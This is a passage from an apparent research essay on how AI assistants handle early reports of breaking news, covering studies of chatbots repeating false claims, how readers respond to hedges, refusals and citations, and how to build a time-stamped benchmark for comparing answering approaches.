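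Cautious people trust official confirmation more than any other sign, but on the day Kirk died it was wrong within half an hour. The times below come from Central Florida Public Media's *33 hours* (2025), which includes NPR's timeline.

| Time on 10 September | Announcement | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| 12:48 p.m. | The university's emergency alert: a suspect is in custody | Wrong: the gunman was still free |
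| 2:40 p.m. | President Trump: Kirk is dead | True |
| 4:00 p.m. | Governor Cox: a "person of interest" is in custody | True as worded, but police later found no link to the shooting |
| 4:21 p.m. | FBI Director Kash Patel: the "subject" for the shooting is in custody | Wrong: Patel announced the person's release at 5:59 p.m. |

An assistant that waited for an official statement would have told students at 4:30 p.m. that police had caught the gunman, about 30 hours too early. Under the threshold rule, that is the dangerous kind of error because it amounts to an all-clear. Waiting two hours after each official announcement would have avoided repeating Patel's mistake, which lasted 98 minutes, but it would also have kept the assistant hedging about Kirk's death until 4:40 p.m. The two-hour wait also happens to fit this case, and it wouldn't have helped with the World Trade Center death toll.

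The wording of an official statement is informative too. A "person of interest" is someone police want to question, so the governor's statement committed him to much less than Patel's did. A model that shortens both to "suspect arrested" loses that difference. If an assistant had written "the FBI director said at 4:21 p.m. that the subject was in custody," that sentence would at least have stayed true.

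An assistant can guard against circular reporting by counting independent origins, but it has to trace each report to its first source. The accusation against the Toronto banker apparently started with an impostor's account.

Frequent revisions suggest that reporters are still learning the facts. If three outlets have changed their death toll in the last hour, the current number will probably change again. But a hoax can look stable because nobody is checking or updating it. Assistants also can't easily measure revision, since a search normally returns only the latest version of a page. They would have to keep earlier copies or repeat the search and compare the results.

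Old training data can supply one more clue. For almost a decade, internet hoaxers have named the same American comedian as the attacker after mass shootings, and Abels and colleagues found that they did so again after Kirk's death. A model trained on reports of the earlier hoaxes has good reason to distrust the new one without any search, but this works only when people reuse a lie.

### When a false report spreads first

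All these clues get weaker when most of the available pages are wrong. Talbot and Olson (2025) argue in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the chatbots in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit made mistakes because false claims spread widely before journalists had finished the reporting that would have refuted them, so most of what the chatbots could retrieve was false.

The false claim that the most chatbots repeated was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel. People shared a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that seemed to show a plane from the Luxembourg airline Cargolux over Iran. The site's flight history showed that none of the flights in question had entered Iranian airspace, and Cargolux denied the story. Six days after the claim appeared, six of the 11 chatbots still repeated it as fact. Perplexity's X account wrote that "multiple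 credible reports" confirmed it.

Most of the five clues would have misled a chatbot. The claim was nearly a week old, and the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried it. NewsGuard rates The Telegraph 75 out of 100 for reliability and News.com.au 100. A chatbot filtering its sources by those ratings would have kept both articles. Tracing the claim to its origin would have worked, because the origin was a screenshot and the flight history that contradicted it was available online.

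Talbot and Olson's explanation therefore only partly fits the cargo plane case. Reliable outlets had covered the subject but repeated the error, and chatbots lacked a prominent correction. The audit didn't count the accurate and inaccurate pages for each claim, so it can't show how much the balance between them matters.

Morgan Wack's working paper, which NPR describes, is more directly relevant to that balance because it found more errors on topics with a shortage of reliable sources. Breaking news often has such a shortage for a few hours.

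A user's wording can make the shortage worse. Reliable outlets had written a good deal about al-Ahmed by midnight, but they had no reason to mention Edward Crabtree, who didn't exist. If a user asked "who's Edward Crabtree?" at that hour, a search for the name would probably have found almost nothing except the hoax and posts about it. The assistant would have done better to search for the event ("who disarmed the Bondi gunman"), which would have led to the real reporting.

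### Adding news to a forecast

Retrieved news can worsen a model's judgement even when the pages are genuine. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites, all about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each model answered every question from memory and again with up to ten news snippets published before the question was posted. The scores below are averages over the four models.

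| Subject | Right without news | Right with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Giving the models news barely changed their overall accuracy, which went from about 64% to 62%. Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning to find out why news lowered accuracy in some subjects. They call one cause rumour overweighting. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model without news said no, with 85% confidence, because governments move slowly. With news, it read headlines describing such tariffs as "likely", took this speculation as evidence that they would happen, and changed its answer to yes, with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not reach that level by the deadline.

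A similar error after an attack would turn "police are looking into reports of a second gunman" into "there was a second gunman". Karkar and Chopra also found that models gave recent headlines too much weight compared with longer-term trends, which is a problem in breaking news, where the latest report is often the least checked.

The study gives examples of these mistakes without counting them, so the share of errors due to rumours is unknown. Each model answered only 25 questions per subject, so one answer moves its score by four points. Forecasting also differs from judging a report about something that has already happened. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, was the only one that improved with news, from about 63% to 66%, but that is a difference of five questions and could easily be luck.

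### Rumours from real attacks

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,090 rumours that had circulated on Twitter during six breaking news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, a model received a feed of posts, gave its account of what had happened and its confidence in that account, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. The researchers had designed the feeds to mislead using only truthful posts, none of which established the rumour.

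The test covered fourteen models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Twelve of them accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the commercial models and 70.3% for those with publicly downloadable weights.

The models' stated confidence gave little warning, so an assistant that relied on it to decide when to hedge would have hedged very little. Hu and colleagues counted how often a model reported confidence of at least 0.8 and then accepted the rumour. This happened at least half the time in 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event. In one example from the Sydney siege, a model accepted with 0.88 confidence that there were 13 hostages in the café, although the posts mentioned 13 people without saying that all of them were hostages.

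Having more copies of a model judge each claim helped only a little. When the researchers took a majority vote of five copies, the vote still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours. A further model that read the feed and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. Copies that read the same posts tend to make the same mistake. Telling two small models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours.

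These rates come from posts chosen to deceive the models, so they don't estimate how often an assistant would believe a rumour in ordinary coverage. As in Zubiaga's study, a "rumour" here may turn out to be true, so accepting one isn't always a false belief. The mistake is to treat the claim as established when the evidence leaves it open. In the first hours of a story, an assistant has to judge whether the evidence settles a claim, and the results suggest that models readily fill gaps with whatever fits.

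Hu and colleagues also built a checker that assesses, before the model decides, whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. Giving models this assessment raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. The same check would be useful for the station reports. The articles about two gunmen would pass it because they contain a direct statement from a witness, but the assistant would still have to ask how the witness knew.

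The checker raised an alarm on 144 of 158 misleading feeds and 7 of 158 ordinary ones. Because half the feeds in that comparison were misleading, about 95% of the alarms were right. If only 1 in 100 feeds were misleading, a thousand feeds would produce about 9 correct alarms and 44 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be right. Users would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Running the check only on events that are a few hours old would help, because doubtful claims are far more common about such events.

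An assistant that required direct support before believing a claim would also doubt many claims that are well established. In feeds that the researchers built the same way around claims that weren't rumours, the checker found direct support only 39% of the time, compared with 6% for rumours.

### What newer models do better

Newer systems are fairly good at using a correction once somebody has published one. For example, they succeeded on the monastery question in the NPR and NewsGuard test. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Russia shelled the building in June. The test took place in July, so fact-checkers had had time to answer the claim.

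In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. Its reporters identified 39 major errors in the first five months, of which Full Fact lists 33 before publication and 6 after.

Many of the early errors concerned the war with Iran. Grok mistook a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for footage of Tel Aviv under missile attack. Grok and one Gemini model identified a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Other errors involved real footage of an earlier, similar event, which directly tests whether a model can detect outdated evidence. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march in London for footage of the May 2026 march. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same wrong answer after the fact-check had appeared.

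Some models corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged aeroplane window got it right the second time. Corrections could also bring new mistakes. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so neither 33 nor 6 gives an error rate, though the drop looks like strong evidence that published corrections help. Most of the errors involved pictures or video, which may be harder to assess than written claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims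 when the company tried them again. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the test shows that Gemini could find a correction but not whether it would have doubted the claim without one.

Models detected conflicts well in the ConflictScore tests, but they have done worse at judging credibility. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit from September 2026 in which seven chatbots answered questions about American elections. In 48.2% of 168 answers, they cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The models may have recognised more of these sites as partisan without saying so, but a reader could not have known that from the answers.

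The evidence on how assistants handle the first two hours of a story is still mostly anecdotes about Grok. Full Fact's trial comes closest to a proper test, but false claims that reach a fact-checker have often circulated for a while, and the trial provides little evidence about true reports that chatbots wrongly doubt. Researchers have not yet measured whether the leading models of late 2026 can use the pages available 90 minutes after an attack to tell which claims will hold up.

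## How readers take refusals, hedges and citations

Even an assistant that judges every claim correctly can leave a reader with a false belief, because each of the four ways of answering depends on what readers do. Declining depends on readers waiting or finding something better. Hedging depends on them noticing the hedge and discounting the claim by roughly the right amount. Attribution depends on them weighing the source, and a direct answer depends on them finding out if it turns out to be wrong.

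Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly with paid participants who answered medical, trivia or general-knowledge questions. The questions had settled answers, and the participants weren't frightened or in danger. The effects may well run in the same direction in the first hours after an attack, but their exact sizes will probably differ.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

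In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. The first of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In the second, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems..."), also at random.

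First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
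| AI answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| AI answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The case for stated uncertainty relied on the assumption that a hedge removes about three-quarters of the harm of an error, but these figures suggest it removes less. Compared with having no AI, a wrong AI answer cut accuracy by 31.7 points without a hedge, 12.7 with a first-person hedge and 16.7 with an impersonal one. The hedges therefore removed roughly 60% and 47% of the harm, respectively. If a confident error carries a penalty of 3, a hedged one would carry a penalty of about 1.2 or 1.6 instead of 0.7. Hedging a claim with a 60% chance of being true would then score slightly worse than silence, and hedging would score better than silence only when that chance was above about 63% or 69%.

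I wouldn't rely much on the decimals, because Kim and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory and their overall accuracy estimates have standard errors of 7 to 10 points. The hedges were also placed at random, so they couldn't help readers identify the doubtful answers.

First-person hedges also seem to make people doubt answers that carry no hedge. The first-person group corrected 44% of the AI's wrong answers that had no hedge, while the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges each corrected 33%. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. After first-person hedges, 21% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% after impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges also lowered people's wish to use the system again, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

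After an attack, "I'm not sure how many gunmen there were" may do more than "reports conflict" to stop a reader from believing in a second gunman, but it is also more likely to make them doubt the evacuation notice in the next sentence. Kim and colleagues didn't test a hedge that gives its reason, such as "only one witness has said this", which might work better than either.

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences are reliable. Kim's participants, by contrast, still agreed with 73% of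 answers that had a first-person hedge. Some would have reached the same answer anyway, and the fluent explanation and links that followed the hedge may have weakened its effect.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across several experiments, 301 participants estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. With ordinary explanations, they would have put more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one only about 59–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

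Adding "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, as intended. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at spotting errors. Full attribution also makes an answer longer, so it could make a weak claim sound solid.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to agree. People got better at estimating whether the assistant was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer. Readers of early news often have the same problem, since they can learn that a death toll is doubtful but can't work out the true one.

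The placement of a hedge may also affect how readers respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked on relations. This gives some support to hedging a whole claim ("two gunmen attacked the station") instead of a single word or number, though the experiment was about decisions made with a model's help, not news.

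### Uncertain numbers

Journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. Participants read short news-style texts about figures such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

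The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range hardly affected it. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

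Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because the number is doubtful. The finding that a range barely affected trust in the messenger is more useful for an assistant. A range describes the evidence, whereas "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, which may be why the first-person hedges in Kim's study made people less keen to use the system.

Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't make people see it as more uncertain. Readers may also overlook "about", which OpenAI's 2025 rules recommended as one way to mark an uncertain figure. "At least 4" is more informative than "about 4", but these experiments didn't test it. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was, so an assistant that gives a wide range should probably say that it is wide.

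All these figures came from official bodies that had measured their own margin of error. A death toll reported 90 minutes after an attack has no measured margin. "Between 4 and 7" would look like a statistical range, when one number comes from a hospital source and the other from an outlet that names no sources. People's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures, which is mildly encouraging for answers about politically charged events.

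### What people think of a refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with replies from what looked like a live chatbot. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group. Half of the other replies were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

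Participants liked false answers better than refusals, though they recognised that these were less accurate than true ones. Definite answers scored almost two points higher than refusals on average. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" got about 1.2, close to the lowest possible score. When refusals were rare, adding that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. When four of 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason made no significant difference. Both reasons would often be true in the first hours of a story, when an assistant would also have to refuse most often.

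But refusals didn't significantly lower people's opinion of the system. At the end of the session, the groups gave it similar ratings for trustworthiness, competence, usefulness and related qualities. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse than other participants at telling true answers from false ones. Refusing didn't lead people to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate either.

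Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on human preferences may teach them to guess. This would add to the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. The incentive from human preferences may be harder to remove, because developers can change how a test scores "I don't know" but can't make users enjoy reading it.

The experiment probably makes refusals look worse than they need to, because its refusals were one line long and offered nothing else, and accepting a false answer had no consequences. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them, and preferred replies that gave safe general information and left out only the harmful details. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) examined this range, from flat refusal to partial compliance. Withholding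 a suspect's name while passing on the evacuation notice is also partial compliance, though the earlier work was about requests that a model might refuse for safety reasons.

Satisfaction ratings don't show what people do after a refusal. The closest evidence comes from Kim's group without AI answers. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges, and answered more questions correctly (74% against 64%). Based on the accuracy figures in the table, an AI answer without a hedge would help people more than searching for themselves only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

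That favours declining, but only where a search leads to good information. Reliable medical pages already existed when Kim's participants went looking, but after the station shooting, a search for the attacker's name leads to posts accusing an innocent man. Most of the regular chatbot news users interviewed for CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* moved back and forth between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources. Such users might take a refusal as a cue to look elsewhere, and a link to the police page could influence where they look.

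### Do links make people trust an answer?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations that the researchers had taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

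Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. The effect was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Readers trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. But each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and readers had to hover over it to see the address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). In the other 90%, random and relevant links looked the same. When readers did check a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without a citation. Readers seem to take a link as a sign that somebody could check the claim, which is a problem because cited pages so often fail to support it.

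Surveys suggest that readers check sources more often. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette. iMEdD Lab reports only 4% across 27 markets from the same survey. The two figures are consistent if the 4% is a share of all respondents, because about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

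People also overstate how much they check. In Kim's raw data, participants clicked a link for 31–35% of answers but said they had used the linked sources for 64–72%. Some may have counted reading a link's title. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if the title matched it, but this check fails when the AI and the headline repeat the same false early report.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer depends more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the properties of the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and recorded the web pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer, while others never checked. A friendlier chatbot led people to agree more with its wrong answers. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search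 did not. That result may not hold for breaking news, because a second chatbot may rely on the same false report.

Hedges can prompt some people to check an answer. In Kim's first-person group, participants searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They still read most hedged answers without searching, which strengthens the case for putting a hedge right next to its claim.

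### People who use chatbots for news

Distrust of chatbots in general doesn't reliably make people careful with a particular answer. Press Gazette reports that 20% of people trust AI chatbots' answers (6% in the UK), compared with 37% who trust news generally. Yet researchers interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) found that people who get news from AI know the answers are imperfect but keep using them.

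A small MIT Media Lab study followed people for four weeks, longer than the one-off experiments. Its 67 participants judged pairs of headlines and images, according to Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. Their unaided performance on new items declined over the month, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*. MIT News reports that the researchers classed a fifth of participants, or about 13 people, as having drifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance.

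This is closer to breaking news than medical trivia is, but the sample is small and the items were finished headlines rather than a developing story. If the decline is real, regular users may become less likely to notice doubtful claims just as they come to rely more on the assistant's wording.

### The continued influence effect

If an assistant gives a false answer, that answer can keep shaping the user's reasoning after they have read a correction, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

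*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early message suggests carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one says they didn't. Participants still tend to mention the flammable liquids when asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read the claim.

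The format resembles following a breaking story, except that the event is fictional and the correction arrives in the same sitting. Someone who read about two gunmen at the station might later accept the police account that there was only one, yet still wonder whether an unrelated arrest means officers have found the second.

Warning people in advance that misinformation can persist doesn't fully stop it from persisting. Blanket hedges such as "details may change" may therefore not work well, though a specific hedge on the false claim might do better. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) suggests that wording the correction well may not help much either.

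The effect may be worst for accusations. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment in which corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative false claims by the same amount. That was enough to cancel the effect of the positive claims but not of the negative ones, which had changed people's attitudes more to begin with. If this applies to a man falsely named as a murderer, clearing him the next day would still leave him worse off than if readers had never seen his name.

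Someone who closes a conversation before the correction comes may be worse off still, because they may never read one. In a hypothetical example, a false claim influences 60% of people who see it without a correction and 30% of those who also see a correction, while 10% of people who never see the claim arrive at the same idea themselves. If a fifth of users later see a correction, the claim still influences 54% of all users (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60%). Correcting the claim for every user would lower this to 30%, and leaving it out of the original answer would have kept the share who believe it at 10%.

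### Telling the user later

An assistant could reduce this harm by contacting users when an answer turns out to be wrong. It would have to save its main claims with their sources, search again after a set time, compare the new reports with those claims, and tell the user if something important had changed. A short message would be enough, such as "Yesterday I told you that there might have been two gunmen. Police now say there was one."

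In January 2025 OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which let users set a prompt to run later and notify them of the result. A user who asked it to check the death toll the next morning would get something close to a correction. But users have to think of asking, and the people who most need a correction believe the first answer was right.

To send corrections automatically, the company would have to keep a record of who asked about which attack, and it may have no way to reach someone who read an AI summary above search results without signing in. A message clearing a wrongly accused man would also repeat his name to people who had forgotten it, although anyone who was told he was the attacker has a strong claim to a correction.

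The new report can also be wrong. If an assistant had sent an update when the FBI director announced that the subject in the Kirk shooting was in custody, it would have had to retract it less than two hours later. How certain an assistant must be before sending an update should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as it does for a first answer. Users should be told at once that an all-clear has been withdrawn, while a rise in the death toll from 4 to 5 can wait until they next open the app.

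## How to test the approaches on the same events

The evidence for the four approaches comes from studies with different questions, models and marking schemes, so their results can't show which approach handles an attack best. A fair comparison would give assistants following each approach the same questions and reports about the same events, and mark all the answers the same way. No public benchmark seems to do all of this for the first hours of a story, though most of the parts for one exist.

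### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Most tests score a refusal no higher than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Suppose that 90 minutes after the station shooting, an assistant guesses that 5 people have died. No report gives that figure, but it matches the police count the next day, so the guess earns full marks. A ranking by accuracy would largely reflect how often each approach guesses.

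Marking rules can bias the result further. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions about facts that may change. Its marking rules gave credit only for a confident, definite answer or a reply that made the right answer obvious, and they generally rejected approximate numbers. GPT-4, tested without web access, refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts and so got no credit for those. The rules suited a study of what models know, but they would penalise a careful answer such as "at least 4".

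A lenient rule has the opposite fault. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers judged single claims from AI answers about politics and current events. They marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise. Ninety minutes after the station shooting, no evidence clearly contradicts "7 dead" or "two gunmen", so both would count as true. A test of breaking news needs a third mark for claims the evidence doesn't yet settle.

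### Choosing the events

In a time-stamped replay, researchers save the reports of an event as they appear, then ask a model a question, giving it only the reports available at a chosen moment. For example, they can provide the reports from the first 90 minutes, ask who was responsible, and compare the answer with what anyone could have known by then.

Besides famous errors, the test set needs true reports that sounded unlikely, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and ordinary events whose first reports proved accurate. An assistant that denies everything would score well on a set made up only of hoaxes and false alarms, which is the weakness of NewsGuard's audits.

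Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a similar bias in tests that ask models to "predict" events that have already happened. Researchers often write such questions from later news articles, which mostly cover things that happened rather than dull things that didn't. In one dataset, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in them.

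A replay can avoid most of this if researchers choose events by a fixed rule, such as every attack, disaster or military strike that several news agencies report in a given month. They should list the claims in circulation during the first hour, before anyone knows which are true. They can also give a model the questions without any reports. If it still does well, the wording probably gives away the answers.

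The number of events matters more than the number of claims, because an assistant's results on claims about the same event tend to be similar. Suppose a test has 100 events with 10 claims each, and results on claims about the same event have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the 1,000 claims by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which makes them equivalent to about 180 independent claims. If the assistant handles 80% of the claims well, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 claims were treated as independent.

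### Freezing the pages

It makes sense to test each approach 1 hour, 6 hours, 24 hours and one week after the event. In the first hour there are mostly early reports, and by six hours officials have often spoken. By 24 hours the death toll is often known, as is the attacker's name if the event was an attack. The one-week test shows whether an assistant still repeats early errors from old pages. A crawler that saves pages every few minutes would also allow a test at 90 minutes.

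Going back later and using a search engine's date filter would take much less work, but it lets in later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filtering on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they searched Google for pages from before the day the question opened and read about 100 results. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

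| At least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| The answer itself | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get past a date filter. Site owners update old pages, as with a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. A "related articles" box can add today's headlines to an old story. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The least obvious leak occurs when a later page doesn't mention an event, which suggests that it didn't happen. For a question from October 2021 about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

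The leaks made a model look much better than it was. On 93 questions, its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about what it would get by always answering 50%. The score improved to 0.11 with pages that gave away the answer or strongly hinted at it. El Lahib and colleagues chose those 93 questions because a search had returned the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. About 27% of pages contained later information for questions from 2025, compared with 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022. Date filters are still poorly suited to breaking news, because Google's filter works by the day and a replay has to separate pages published 90 minutes after an event from those published 6 hours after it.

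Even if researchers save the pages, a search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a 2020 date limit and got prominent results about US politics, although people linked that date with politics only after the Capitol riot in 2021. A week after the station shooting, a search engine that had learned from users' clicks would probably rank the police statement above the two-gunmen articles. Researchers should save the order of the results along with the pages, or use a simple search method that has learned nothing from later events.

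In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used an archive of fixed monthly news snapshots instead of live search. They gave the model only articles published at least a month before each question's answer was due. That gap is safe for forecasting, but a test of first-day answers has to include articles published that day.

The model may also remember the event from training. Paleka and colleagues treat stated knowledge cutoffs as rough guides and recommend using events at least a few months after the cutoff, or only events after the model's release. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) swaps real names for invented ones and checks whether the model's verdicts change. Swapping names would let researchers reuse older events such as the Boston Marathon bombing, though a model may well recognise the bombing of a marathon even with the city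 renamed.

### Asking the questions

Testers should ask the assistant several questions about the same event at each moment. For the station shooting, a neutral question might be "How many people attacked the station?" Another would assume something false, such as "Have police caught the second gunman?" A third might assume something true but surprising, because otherwise an assistant could do well by rejecting every premise that sounds odd.

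The same model should answer under four sets of instructions, one for each approach. If a cautious product from one company were compared with a direct product from another, any difference could come from the approach, the model or the search engine. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) shows how much a change of search system can affect results. The researchers tested models on questions about recent news using a search program they had built, then tested two of the models with their developers' own search services. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. The researchers could only speculate about the reasons.

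### Grading each claim twice

Graders then split each answer into claims that they can check separately. Wilde and colleagues keep a claim only if it makes sense on its own, is specific enough to verify, contains a single assertion and is faithful to the answer. When an answer attributes a statement to a source, graders should mark both the attribution and the statement itself. For example, "A hospital source told a news agency that at least 4 people are dead" contains one claim about what the source said and another about the deaths.

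Answers with more claims are more likely to include a false one, so models can rank differently by the share of their claims that are false than by the share of their answers with a false claim. In NewsBench, 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims were false on average, compared with 3.6% of Grok 4.3's. But Grok made more claims per answer, and 43% of its answers had at least one false claim, compared with 41% of Claude's. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, did far better on both measures, with 0.85% and 9%.

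Each claim then gets one grade for whether the evidence available at the time supported it and another for whether it turned out to be true.

| | Proved true | Proved false |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence at the time supported it | "At least 4 people are dead" | The FBI director's announcement that the subject in the Kirk shooting was in custody |
| The evidence at the time didn't settle it | A guess that exactly 5 people are dead | "Two gunmen" or "7 dead" |

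A single answer key merges some of these cells. Suzgun and colleagues used same-day BBC articles as a key, and these record what a careful outlet believed that day. Under a key written a year later, the lucky guess would count as knowledge and the FBI director's error would count as the assistant's own.

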